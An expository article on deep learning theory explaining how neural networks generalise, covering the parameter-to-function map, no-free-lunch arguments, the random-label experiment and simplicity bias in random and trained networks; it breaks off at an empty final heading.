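# How neural networks generalise beyond their training distribution, and the role of the parameter-to-function map

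## Why fitting the training data does not settle behaviour on new inputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through layers of simple arithmetic units to produce an output, such as the label "frog". Designers fix the arrangement of units and layers, called the architecture, before training. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In SGD, a computer takes a small random batch of examples with known answers, calculates how wrong the network's outputs are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with more batches, often until the network gets every training example right. But people already have the answers to those examples. They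 want the network to give good answers on other inputs, which is called generalisation.

Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and researchers routinely train networks with over a million weights on it. In a network that large, many different settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly, but these settings can classify a new image differently.

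A point in parameter space is one complete setting of a network's weights, and a point in function space is one complete rule from inputs to outputs. The architecture determines which function each setting computes, and this correspondence is called the parameter-to-function map, or parameter-function map. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, write it as a map from a set of parameter settings Θ to a set of functions F, taking each θ to the function f_θ. Many settings can compute the same function. For instance, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the outputs. SGD moves through parameter space, but how well the network generalises depends only on the function its final weights compute.

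### Counting what the data leave open

For photographs, the number of possible functions is too large to mean much. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies in detail a toy problem that allows an exact count. The input is a string of seven bits and the output is a single bit. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a table with 128 rows and a 0 or 1 in each. That makes 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38.

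Suppose training supplies the correct answers for 64 of the 128 rows. A function that fits the training data must match those 64 answers, but it can give either answer on each of the other 64 rows. So 2^64 functions, nearly 2 × 10^19, fit perfectly, and exactly one of them is right everywhere. A learner that picks one of these functions at random has an even chance of being right on each unseen row. It will get about 32 of the 64 right, and more than 95% of picks will get between 24 and 40 right. Mingard and colleagues tested such a learner, and it did no better than chance.

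They also trained networks on 64 rows, using ten layers of 40 units each, which is large enough to express essentially any of the 2^128 functions. The standard version of this network did much better than the random picker on simple target functions, but both did poorly on very complex ones. The network could have represented functions that fit the training rows but got the other rows wrong, so its success on simple targets came from its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data.

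### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out, in one sense, a learner whose bias is good for everything. If every possible labelling of the inputs outside the training set is equally likely, then every learner does exactly as well on those inputs, on average, as random guessing.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this point with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which gives eight kinds of bowl. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict the other two, which could turn out in four ways. Any prediction is entirely right in one of the four cases, half right in two, and entirely wrong in one, so its average error across the four cases is one half. This is true whether the learner expects more of the same or expects the pattern to reverse.

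An obvious objection to the no-free-lunch theorems is that they give equal weight to every labelling of the unseen inputs. This assumes that nothing already seen bears on those inputs, which rules out learning from the start. Sterkenburg and Grünwald raise this objection and argue that anyone who wants to conclude that all algorithms are equally good must justify the weighting. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, treats the weighting as a mathematical tool rather than a description of reality. He concludes that a learner does well to the degree that it is aligned with the problems it meets, and that observing that real problems are not uniformly random is not enough to choose a learner.

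A weaker claim holds despite the dispute, and it is enough here. For any fixed rule for making predictions from data, there is some situation where that rule fails and another would have succeeded. A learner without an inductive bias is the random picker in the 7-bit problem, so having a bias is not a defect. The important questions are which bias a network has and whether it suits the task.

### What statistical guarantees cover, and the random-label experiment

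Statisticians' proofs that learning works do not contradict the theorem, because they use a different measure of error and add assumptions. The central assumption in statistical learning theory is that training examples and later examples are all independent draws from one unknown probability distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). A function's true risk is the probability that it gets a fresh draw from this distribution wrong. The theory also limits the class of functions the learner may choose from.

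The simplest guarantee takes a few lines. Suppose a function has true risk above ε. The chance that it nevertheless gets m independent training examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). If the class contains |H| functions, the chance that any such bad function slips through is at most |H| times that. Set this equal to a small tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits the training data perfectly has

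true risk ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For the 7-bit problem with 64 independent draws and δ = 0.05, a class of only 1,024 functions gives a bound of about 0.16, so a function that fits is wrong on at most 16% of fresh draws. If the class holds all 2^128 functions, the bound is about 1.43, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. The guarantee comes from the class being small or, more generally, having limited capacity to fit arbitrary data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) stresses that the guarantee does not depend on whether the individual functions in the class are simple, so an equally small class of complicated functions would give the same bound.

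Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether SGD reaches only a few of the functions a large network can express, which would make its class of functions small in practice. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images, and trained standard networks with the same settings as for the original labels. The figures below are for training without explicit regularisers, such as a penalty on large weights, which are normally used to discourage memorising.

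| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

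Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network trained on random labels without any retuning reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the test images, where chance is 0.1%.

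The Inception network that scores 85.75% with true labels and the one that scores 9.78% with random labels share the same architecture, algorithm and images. A generalisation bound that depends only on these three things must therefore be the same for both networks, and if it is loose enough to hold for the second, it is too loose to be useful for the first. Networks can still generalise, as the results for true labels show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and that informative ones must also use such things as the norms of the weights, the geometry of the data or the bias of the algorithm.

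The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit, and Mingard and colleagues trace the question to him. The random-label experiment later brought it to a new generation of researchers. Some think the result should have caused less surprise. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that simple linear models reproduce the same phenomena, and that a learner can safely have a huge class of functions so long as it has a soft preference among those that fit. This seems right, but it does not explain where a neural network gets such a preference.

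### Three kinds of new input

All the test images above came from the same collection as the training images. New inputs can be much more demanding when the i.i.d. assumption does not hold.

On fresh draws from the training distribution, the statistical guarantees apply if the function class is small enough, and more data helps. If every 7-bit string is equally likely, even the random picker improves. Once it has seen 64 of the 128 rows, half of all later draws fall on rows it knows, so its overall error drops from one half to one quarter. This is why Wolpert insists on counting errors only on inputs outside the training set. A new photograph almost never matches a training image pixel for pixel, so inductive bias matters here too. But anyone can measure the error by holding back some examples from the same source and testing on them.

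Familiar inputs can also appear in different proportions. Suppose a classifier has 1% error because it misclassifies every image of one rare type, which makes up 1% of the training distribution. If that type later makes up half of the inputs, the error rises to 50%. The original guarantee no longer holds, but the increase in error is still bounded. If the correct answers stay the same and no input becomes more than w times as common, the error can grow by a factor of at most w. In this example w is 50, and the error grows by the full factor of 50.

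For inputs that the training process never produces, there is no finite w. Suppose every training string in the 7-bit problem begins with 0, and the network learns all 64 such strings without a mistake. The true risk is then exactly zero, as it is for all 2^64 functions that match those rows, including the one that is wrong on every string beginning with 1. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between these functions, and neither can a held-out test set from the same source. The network's answer on a string beginning with 1 therefore depends wholly on its inductive bias. Off-distribution inputs, those that the training process would rarely or never produce, are at or near this extreme.

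### Two questions, and two candidate answers

Mingard and colleagues urge separating two questions about why neural networks generalise. The first is why overparameterised networks generalise at all, when nearly all the functions that fit their training data predict poorly on new inputs. The second is why one training method works better than another, such as why small batches sometimes give better results than large ones, or why a particular regulariser helps. Practitioners mostly care about the second question, and a gain of a few percentage points can matter a great deal to them.

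In the table, the small Inception network scored 85.75% with no explicit regularisers and 89.05% with two of them. Both figures are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so regularisers cannot be the main answer to the first question. The questions are harder to separate in other results. On ImageNet, removing all the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 the gap between the fully connected network and the Inception network is over 33 points. An explanation of why networks beat chance may therefore leave much of their performance unexplained.

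There are two main candidate answers to the first question. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-to-function map assigns vastly more parameter settings to simple functions than to complex ones, so almost any method of finding weights that fit the training data will tend to find a simple function. The other answer is that gradient descent itself tends to find solutions that generalise well. This tendency is called implicit regularisation because it is not written into the loss.

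The two explanations are compatible, and both may apply to a real network. Both also need a further claim about the world, because a bias towards simple functions helps only where the right answers are simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that people who give explanations of this type tend to label some property of individual functions "simplicity" and then treat its link to good predictions as obvious. They know of no theorem that establishes this link. It is easier to check whether networks have such a bias. For the first explanation, the check does not even require training, since one can draw weights at random and look at the functions they produce.

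## How random parameters favour simple functions

Drawing a network's weights at random gives every function some probability of turning up. Let p(θ) be the probability density for the weights θ, for instance a separate bell curve (a Gaussian) for each weight. The prior over functions is

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where 1[f_θ = f] is 1 if the weights θ compute the function f and 0 if they do not. The integral adds up the density over the region of parameter space that computes f. If the density is uniform, P(f) is simply the share of the volume that belongs to f. "Prior" is the Bayesian word for a probability that applies before any data arrive.

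Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size, but sampling gives an estimate. For the 7-bit problem, a researcher draws random weights, runs the network on all 128 inputs, and records the 128 outputs. The estimate of P(f) is the fraction of N such draws that produce f. Sampling works only for fairly probable functions. A function that appears once gets an estimate of 1/N even if its true probability is far lower, so researchers usually leave such functions out of their plots.

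### A perceptron with two inputs

The smallest example, a perceptron with two binary inputs, can be worked out without sampling. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Here the inputs are x₁ and x₂, and their weights, w₁ and w₂, are drawn independently from the same continuous density, which is symmetric around zero.

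The input (0,0) always gives a total of 0, so its output is always 0. The total is w₂ for (0,1), w₁ for (1,0) and w₁ + w₂ for (1,1). Six cases cover everything:

| Weights | Probability | Output on (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Inputs mapped to 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 1/4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | constant 0 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | x₁ and not x₂ |
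| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | x₂ and not x₁ |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | copy x₁ |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | copy x₂ |
| Both positive | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | x₁ or x₂ |

The number of inputs mapped to 1 is therefore 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. Eight functions have f(0,0) = 0. If all eight were equally likely, the constant function would have probability 1/8, but it has probability 1/4. Part of the difference arises because the perceptron cannot compute two of the eight ("x₁ and x₂", and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂"). If the other six were equally likely, the constant function would still have probability only 1/6.

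### The general theorem

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the same pattern holds for any number of inputs. A Boolean function takes a string of bits to a single bit. Let t be the number of inputs that it maps to 1. For a perceptron with n binary inputs, if flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, then

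P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1.

To prove this, fix the magnitudes of the weights and let only their signs vary. All 2^n sign patterns are equally likely, so it is enough to show that each one gives a different t. Let A be the set of positive weights, and let the size of any set of weights be the sum of their magnitudes. An input switches on some set X of weights, and the perceptron's total is the size of the part of X inside A minus the size of the part outside A. Now let Y be the set of weights that are in exactly one of X and A. The size of Y equals the size of A minus the perceptron's total, so the output is 1 exactly when Y is smaller than A. As X runs through all possible sets, Y does too, so t is the number of sets smaller than A. With probability 1, no two sets have the same size, so each choice of A gives a different t.

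The bias comes from differences in how many functions share each value of t. With five inputs, each t has probability 1/32. Only one function has t = 0, so its probability is 1/32. The perceptron can compute 370 functions with t = 16, so their average probability is 1/11,840. Mingard and colleagues measure this kind of simplicity by entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs mapped to 1. H is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split.

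Most networks also add an adjustable constant, called a bias term (unrelated to inductive bias), to the total. A tiny random bias term halves the probability of the all-zeros function, because the input (0, …, 0) now has an even chance of either output. The lost half goes to the function that outputs 1 only on (0, …, 0). Similarly, the all-ones function, which was impossible before, takes half the probability of the function that outputs 1 on everything except (0, …, 0). As the spread of the bias term grows, both constant functions become more likely, and each approaches probability 1/2, because a large enough constant determines the output regardless of the weights.

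The effect of hidden layers depends on what each unit does with its total. If the units pass it on unchanged, extra layers don't change the distribution of t. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero. The 2019 paper proves that with ReLU layers and no bias terms, the all-zeros function has probability at least 2^(−n). It also proves, for infinitely wide layers, that adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy, whatever the inputs are, and lowers it if the inputs are not all perfectly correlated. With bias terms, this holds if their spread is large enough or the network is already deep enough.

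The bias towards low entropy has one exception. If the input bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a bias term gives each input and its negation opposite outputs, so exactly half of all inputs map to 1. Adding hidden ReLU layers quickly restores the bias towards low entropy.

### Sampling a network with hidden layers

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output. It can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions from those inputs to that output. They sampled up to 10^10 sets of weights to rank the functions by how often they appeared, and 10^8 to compare each function's frequency with its complexity.

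If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of any repeat in 10^8 draws would be about 1.5 × 10^(−23), but many functions came up repeatedly. Their frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and changing the weight distribution made little difference to the overall curve. The frequencies also fitted Zipf's law, under which the r-th most frequent function has probability 1/(r ln 2^128). Extrapolating this law to all 2^128 functions gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude, although 10^10 draws can resolve ten at most.

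To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs, in numerical order of the inputs, and calculated its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts a string into "words" from left to right, ending each word as soon as it is no longer a copy of earlier material. Patterned strings have few words. The string 0101… has three: 0, then 1, then one long copy. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, times log₂ of the string's length, which is 7 here. So 0101… scores 21. The two constant strings score 7 by definition.

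Every frequent function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest frequency at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. A coarser check used a larger, four-layer convolutional network, which labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under 250 random settings of its weights. There are too many possible labellings to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats, so the team calculated them using an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. The more probable labellings were again simpler, as measured by how many images lie close to a change of label.

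### Why probable functions have short descriptions

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives a general argument for expecting this pattern. The argument applies to any fixed rule that turns many possible inputs into fewer possible outputs. In a network's parameter-to-function map, the inputs are settings of the weights and each output is a whole function.

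The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose someone already has the map and knows how many inputs it has. A short program can then run through every input, record the outputs, and list each output x with its probability P(x). From this list, a standard method of data compression gives each output a codeword of about log₂(1/P(x)) + 1 bits, so that common outputs get short codewords. An output with probability 1/1,024 gets one of about 11 bits. The program plus the codeword is a complete description of x, and the shortest description cannot be longer than this one. So

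K(x, given the map) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + constant,

which rearranges to P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x, given the map) + constant). If the map itself is simple, having it in advance saves little, and the plain K(x) can take the place of the conditional one. No algorithm can compute K(x) in general, so the last step replaces it with a computable estimate K̃, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and uses two constants a and b to take up the slack. For functions, this gives

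P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

The last step is an assumption that needs testing, and only the version with the true K has a proof. Five conditions apply:

1. The map is simple, so its own description is much shorter than that of a typical output.
2. There are many more inputs than outputs.
3. There are many outputs.
4. The map is not linear.
5. The map does not mainly produce outputs that look random but have short programs, such as the digits of π, because K̃ would overrate their complexity.

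Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet all five conditions. A description of the map only has to say that the weights are put into the architecture, which is then evaluated on every input. The length of this description grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while a typical function on n bits takes 2^n bits to write down. They regard the fifth condition as the least understood, and their evidence for it is that no function in their samples was both frequent and complex.

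Dingle and colleagues constructed a counterexample that shows why the first condition matters. They filled a 32 × 32 table with random entries of −1 and 1, multiplied it by random binary vectors, and replaced each number in the result with 0 or 1 according to its sign. Over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but an output's probability was unrelated to its complexity. The map's description included over a thousand arbitrary numbers, which shaped the outputs. When they instead built the table by shifting one simple row one step at a time, the bias towards simple outputs appeared. In a neural network, the random parameters are the map's inputs and do not count towards its description.

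### What the bound leaves open

The formula gives an upper bound on P(f) but no lower bound, so a simple function can still be very improbable. Leonid Levin's coding theorem, the classical result behind this work, gives both bounds for a universal computer that runs random programs. The shortest program for x is run with probability 2^(−K(x)), so x must be at least that likely. A network with a fixed architecture does not run arbitrary programs written in its weights, so a function with a short program is not guaranteed any share of parameter space. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a signature of this kind of bias. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows, however, that outputs far below the upper bound come from unusually simple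 inputs. Most inputs are complex, so a random draw seldom produces any of these outputs.

The constants a and b need estimates too. A rough estimate of a is log₂ of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity among them, and b is zero by default. But in most of their tests, Dingle and colleagues set b from sampled data, and for one map they had to fit a as well. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* notes that a little sampling is usually enough. Because b was usually set from the data, these tests are stricter about the curve's shape than its height.

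More basically, the bound does not show that any particular map is biased, since a map that gave every output the same probability would satisfy it. If a map is strongly biased, the bound limits which outputs can have high probability, but the bias has to be established separately. The theorem above does this for the perceptron, while the evidence for larger networks comes mostly from sampling. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* describes the general question of which systems show the effect as unsettled.

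Even when each simple function has a high P(f), a random draw may be complex more often than not, because complex functions are far more numerous. In a 7-input perceptron without a bias term, no function is more probable than the all-zeros function, which still turns up in only one draw out of 128.

### How many input bits must change

A function can also be called simple if small changes to its input rarely change its output. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved a bound on this sensitivity for very wide ReLU networks with random weights. For large n, the nearest string that such a network classifies differently from any given n-bit string is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If the bits are flipped at random instead, the number of flips needed to change the classification grows in proportion to n, and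 was about n/3 in simulations.

For strings of 1,000 bits, changing a random network's classification takes about five well-chosen bit flips or over 300 random ones. For a classifier picked uniformly from all possible classifiers, it would take one well-chosen flip or two random ones.

A rough calculation explains why changing a network's output takes more random bit flips than chosen ones. The network outputs 0 or 1 according to the sign of a number, and flipping one of the n input bits shifts that number by at most about 2/√n of its typical size. Random shifts partly cancel, so h of them add up to about 2√(h/n) of the typical size, which can be enough to reverse the sign when h is around n/4. Reaching the nearest string with a different output takes far fewer flips, because they can be chosen to shift the number in the same direction. In simulated networks with two hidden layers, the coefficient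 for the nearest string was within 1.5% of the predicted value. The scaling with n also holds for other types of unit, though for some the coefficient can shrink exponentially with depth.

### Is the bias only towards near-constant functions?

The bias described so far might only be a bias towards nearly constant functions. A function that outputs 0 almost everywhere has low entropy, compresses well and rarely changes its output when an input bit is flipped. If random networks favour only such functions, their bias amounts to guessing the more common label, which would not explain how a network learns to tell frogs from ships. The perceptron theorem cannot rule this out, because it concerns only the number of 1s in a function's output.

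One reply is to compare only functions that map the same number of inputs to 1 and see whether any bias remains. Among the functions of a 7-input perceptron that map exactly half of the inputs to 1, Mingard and colleagues found that the seven most frequent were those that copy a single input, such as 0101…. These functions are simple even though they have maximum entropy. With five inputs and Gaussian weights, a copying function is about ten times as likely as the average function with the same number of 1s. With uniformly distributed weights, it is only about three times as likely. A bias towards structured functions therefore remains, but in a perceptron it is much weaker than the bias towards constant functions. In the five-input Gaussian case, a copying function has a probability of around 1 in 1,200, compared with 1 in 32 for the constant function.

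Networks with hidden layers provide better evidence, though it comes from trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a network only on target functions that split their inputs exactly evenly between two labels. Its error varied widely and was lower for targets with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity. A learner that could only guess the more common label would have done equally badly on all of them.

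In tests on 100 different 7-bit target functions, Mingard, Pointing and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the equivalence between quantum neural networks and perceptrons*, found that a network can favour near-constant functions without favouring simple functions that split the labels evenly. A quantum neural network replaces the layers of units with an adjustable quantum circuit, and its behaviour depends on how the input is encoded. With some encodings, it behaved as the sceptic described, doing well when one label was rare and failing on patterned functions with an even split. (One of these encodings also learned parity, which outputs 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd, but it was designed to favour parity.) An ordinary network with one hidden layer did well both when one label was rare and on many evenly split functions, provided their Lempel-Ziv complexity was low. So ordinary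 networks have a large bias towards near-constant functions, but it is not their only bias.

### Does the result depend on the measure of complexity?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, which is negligible for very long strings but might not be for a 128-bit string. Lempel-Ziv complexity avoids this problem but detects only some kinds of regularity, and its value can change with the order of the inputs. With enough freedom to choose a measure, one could call almost any set of probable functions simple.

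Valle Pérez and colleagues responded by repeating the comparison with other measures, including entropy, the size of the smallest logical expression of a standard form that computes the function, and two measures of how often flipping one or two input bits changes the output. The measures correlated with one another, and on all of them, functions with high probability generally had low complexity. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the Lempel-Ziv algorithm. But some agreement was bound to occur, because constant functions score low on all of these measures and random ones score high.

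Parity is a more revealing case because it is simple by one measure and complex by others. A very short program can compute it, but flipping any single bit changes the answer, so it is as sensitive as a function can be. Written in the standard form, a list of input patterns joined by "or", 7-bit parity needs 64 patterns, none of which can be merged. De Palma and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a random wide network computes parity with a probability that is exponentially small in the number of input bits, n. For parity, then, P(f) agrees with the sensitivity measures rather than with program length.

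Lempel-Ziv complexity can also overstate how complex a function is for a network. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on targets with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score, it still generalised better than chance. They take this as a sign that the network's bias follows a finer notion of complexity. The evidence is partly circular, because they generated those targets by randomly drawing the same network's weights, but it shows that the score doesn't capture some regularities the network can use.

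Functions with high P(f) tend to be simple on several measures at once, but many functions with short programs have tiny P(f), so it is too broad to say that networks favour functions with short programs. Which short-program functions have tiny P(f) depends partly on the network. The one-hidden-layer network in the 2024 comparison did poorly on parity, but Mingard and colleagues point out that other architectures have a better inductive bias towards it.

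## Which parts of the architecture set the preference

Random networks favour simple functions and trained networks generalise, but the first fact might not explain the second. One test is to weaken the preference for simple functions and see whether the network generalises worse. This is hard with a ReLU network, because changing the spread of its random weights barely changes P(f). Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced ReLU with tanh in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of the 2023 preprint on the 7-bit problem.

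### Ordered and chaotic networks

ReLU and tanh are activation functions, the rules that units apply to their totals before passing them on. ReLU has no natural scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by a positive number, so the output keeps its sign and the network still computes the same function. Tanh has a scale because it leaves small totals almost unchanged but squashes large ones towards −1 or 1. A tanh unit with small weights is nearly linear, while the output of one with very large weights is nearly always close to −1 or 1.

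Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the random weights, adjusted for the width of the layer. Suppose two slightly different inputs pass through a deep tanh network. If σ_w is small, each layer shrinks the difference between them, and the bias terms, which are the same for both inputs, dominate. After many layers the two signals are almost identical. This is the ordered regime. In the chaotic regime, where σ_w is large, small differences grow from layer to layer until the signals have little in common.

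An appendix to the preprint by Mingard and colleagues works out the extreme case. In an infinitely wide random network, the outputs on m different inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. As the depth and σ_w both grow without limit, the correlations between these outputs fall to zero. Each output is then an independent coin toss, and every function has the same prior probability:

P(f) = 2^(−m).

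For the 7-bit problem, m is 128, and using this network would be no different from picking a function at random. There is no formula yet for how quickly the bias fades as networks approach this limit.

The boundary between the regimes is sharp only in infinitely deep networks, where it lies at σ_w = 1 for tanh. In the *Peer Review File* published with the 2025 paper, the team reports that the change is gradual at ten layers, and that the bias starts to weaken noticeably at around σ_w = 1.5. In deeper networks, the change would start closer to 1. Extra depth can therefore make random functions more complex when the layers are tanh with large weights, although extra ReLU layers tend to make them simpler.

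### Weakening the bias in the 7-bit problem

Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units and varied σ_w from 1 to 8. They estimated P(f) from 10^8 random draws of the weights. At σ_w = 1, the results closely resembled those for a ReLU network. The simplicity bias weakened as σ_w rose but was still large at σ_w = 8, where they estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

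They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of SGD and cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. They stopped training each network as soon as it got all 64 right, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function.

On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. At σ_w = 1, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target, whereas at σ_w = 8 training typically produced a function more complex than the target, even though the target itself fitted the training data perfectly.

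The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a network that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on some others. The shortfall on each complex target can be tiny because there are so many complex targets. It becomes visible on parity, where a network's predictions can be worse than guessing, according to the preprint.

### Why a weaker bias does so much damage

A network can do badly even when it still favours the simplest functions by a factor of 10^25, because complex functions are so much more numerous. There are 2^K strings of K bits, so the number of functions whose shortest description has K bits grows roughly as 2^K. By an ideal measure, about half of all functions have the maximum complexity.

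Let P(K) be the probability that a random network computes any function of complexity K, which is the sum of P(f) over all such functions. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), then

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

At α = 1 the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. If α is lower, P(K) rises exponentially with K. At α = 0.8, for example, any one function of 28 bits is 2^80, or about 10^24, times as probable as any one function of 128 bits. But there are 2^100 times as many functions of 128 bits, so a random network is still about a million times more likely to produce a function of 128 bits than one of 28.

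Mingard and colleagues measured P(K) using Lempel-Ziv complexity and found that it was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 and skewed heavily towards complex functions at σ_w = 8.

A rough calculation shows what this does to learning. Of the 2^128 functions, about 2^64 match any given 64 training labels, and most of these have a complexity near 128. Together, their prior weight is about 2^64 × 2^(−128α). A target of complexity K has weight 2^(−αK), which is larger only if

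K < 128 − 64/α.

With α = 1, the target outweighs these accidental fits if its complexity is below 64 bits. With α = 0.8 the limit falls to 48 bits, and with α = 0.6 to about 21. At α = 0.5 it reaches zero, so the bias is too weak for any target to outweigh the accidental fits, even though the simplest functions are still 2^64 times as probable as the most complex ones. The calculation ignores functions that closely resemble the target.

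The team also tried discarding every function above some maximum complexity, this time with 100 training inputs. All the learners did best when the maximum equalled the target's complexity. As the maximum rose above that, the random picker's error grew linearly. The guarantee for finite classes predicts this, because the logarithm of the number of allowed functions grows in proportion to the maximum. The σ_w = 1 network's error hardly changed, since it seldom produced the newly allowed functions. In 10^4 samples it produced no solution with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, while the σ_w = 8 network produced none below about 70.

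These experiments only weaken the bias. The team could not make it much stronger than normal. P(K) stayed roughly flat when σ_w fell below 1, and at very small σ_w the network became effectively linear. So the results support the claim that networks need a bias of roughly this strength, but they don't test whether a stronger one would be better.

### Did the weight scale also change the training?

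SGD also starts from the random weights, so changing σ_w changes the training as well as the prior. Large weights push tanh units towards −1 or 1, where their slope is close to zero, so little gradient passes through them. The σ_w = 8 networks might have generalised badly for this reason, whatever their prior.

Mingard and colleagues addressed this by predicting the results of SGD without running it. For each level of complexity K, they took the five functions closest to the target and averaged (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m training examples. They then multiplied this average by P(K). The predictions matched the main trends in SGD's results for three targets and several training set sizes, at both σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. Using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

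This is good evidence that the prior matters, though the prediction matches only the complexity of the learned functions, not which functions SGD finds. It also assumes that a few of the best functions at each level can represent all of them.

ReLU networks provide another check because a larger σ_w changes their starting point but hardly affects their prior. According to the *Peer Review File*, ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy still generalised well as σ_w increased, so large starting weights are not harmful in themselves. But with mean squared error, a loss that penalises the squared distance from a target number, both ReLU and tanh networks generalised worse at larger σ_w. The prior cannot explain this for ReLU, so the weight scale must also affect generalisation through training. The *Peer Review File* attributes this to the scale of the last layer, which matters more when outputs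 must match specific numbers.

The main tanh experiment used cross-entropy, so the prior is the more likely explanation there. But the ReLU check can't settle the matter, because ReLU units don't flatten out at large inputs as tanh units do.

### From seven bits to images

One referee rejected the paper, calling the seven inputs and the small network "extremely unrealistic" and doubting that the result reveals much about deep learning. The team replied that physicists learned much about magnets from the Ising model, which leaves out most details of real magnetic materials. They also added a test with 128 input bits, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple targets but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all.

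They also trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The error grew with σ_w and depth. Before training, networks with σ_w = 2 were much more likely than those with σ_w = 1 to give the MNIST images a complex labelling. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

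All of this fits the 7-bit results. But the team could not calculate the (1 − ε)^m term for images, so they could not repeat the prediction that best distinguishes the effect of the prior from that of SGD. The argument for images therefore depends on their similarity to the 7-bit problem.

### Choosing the activation function

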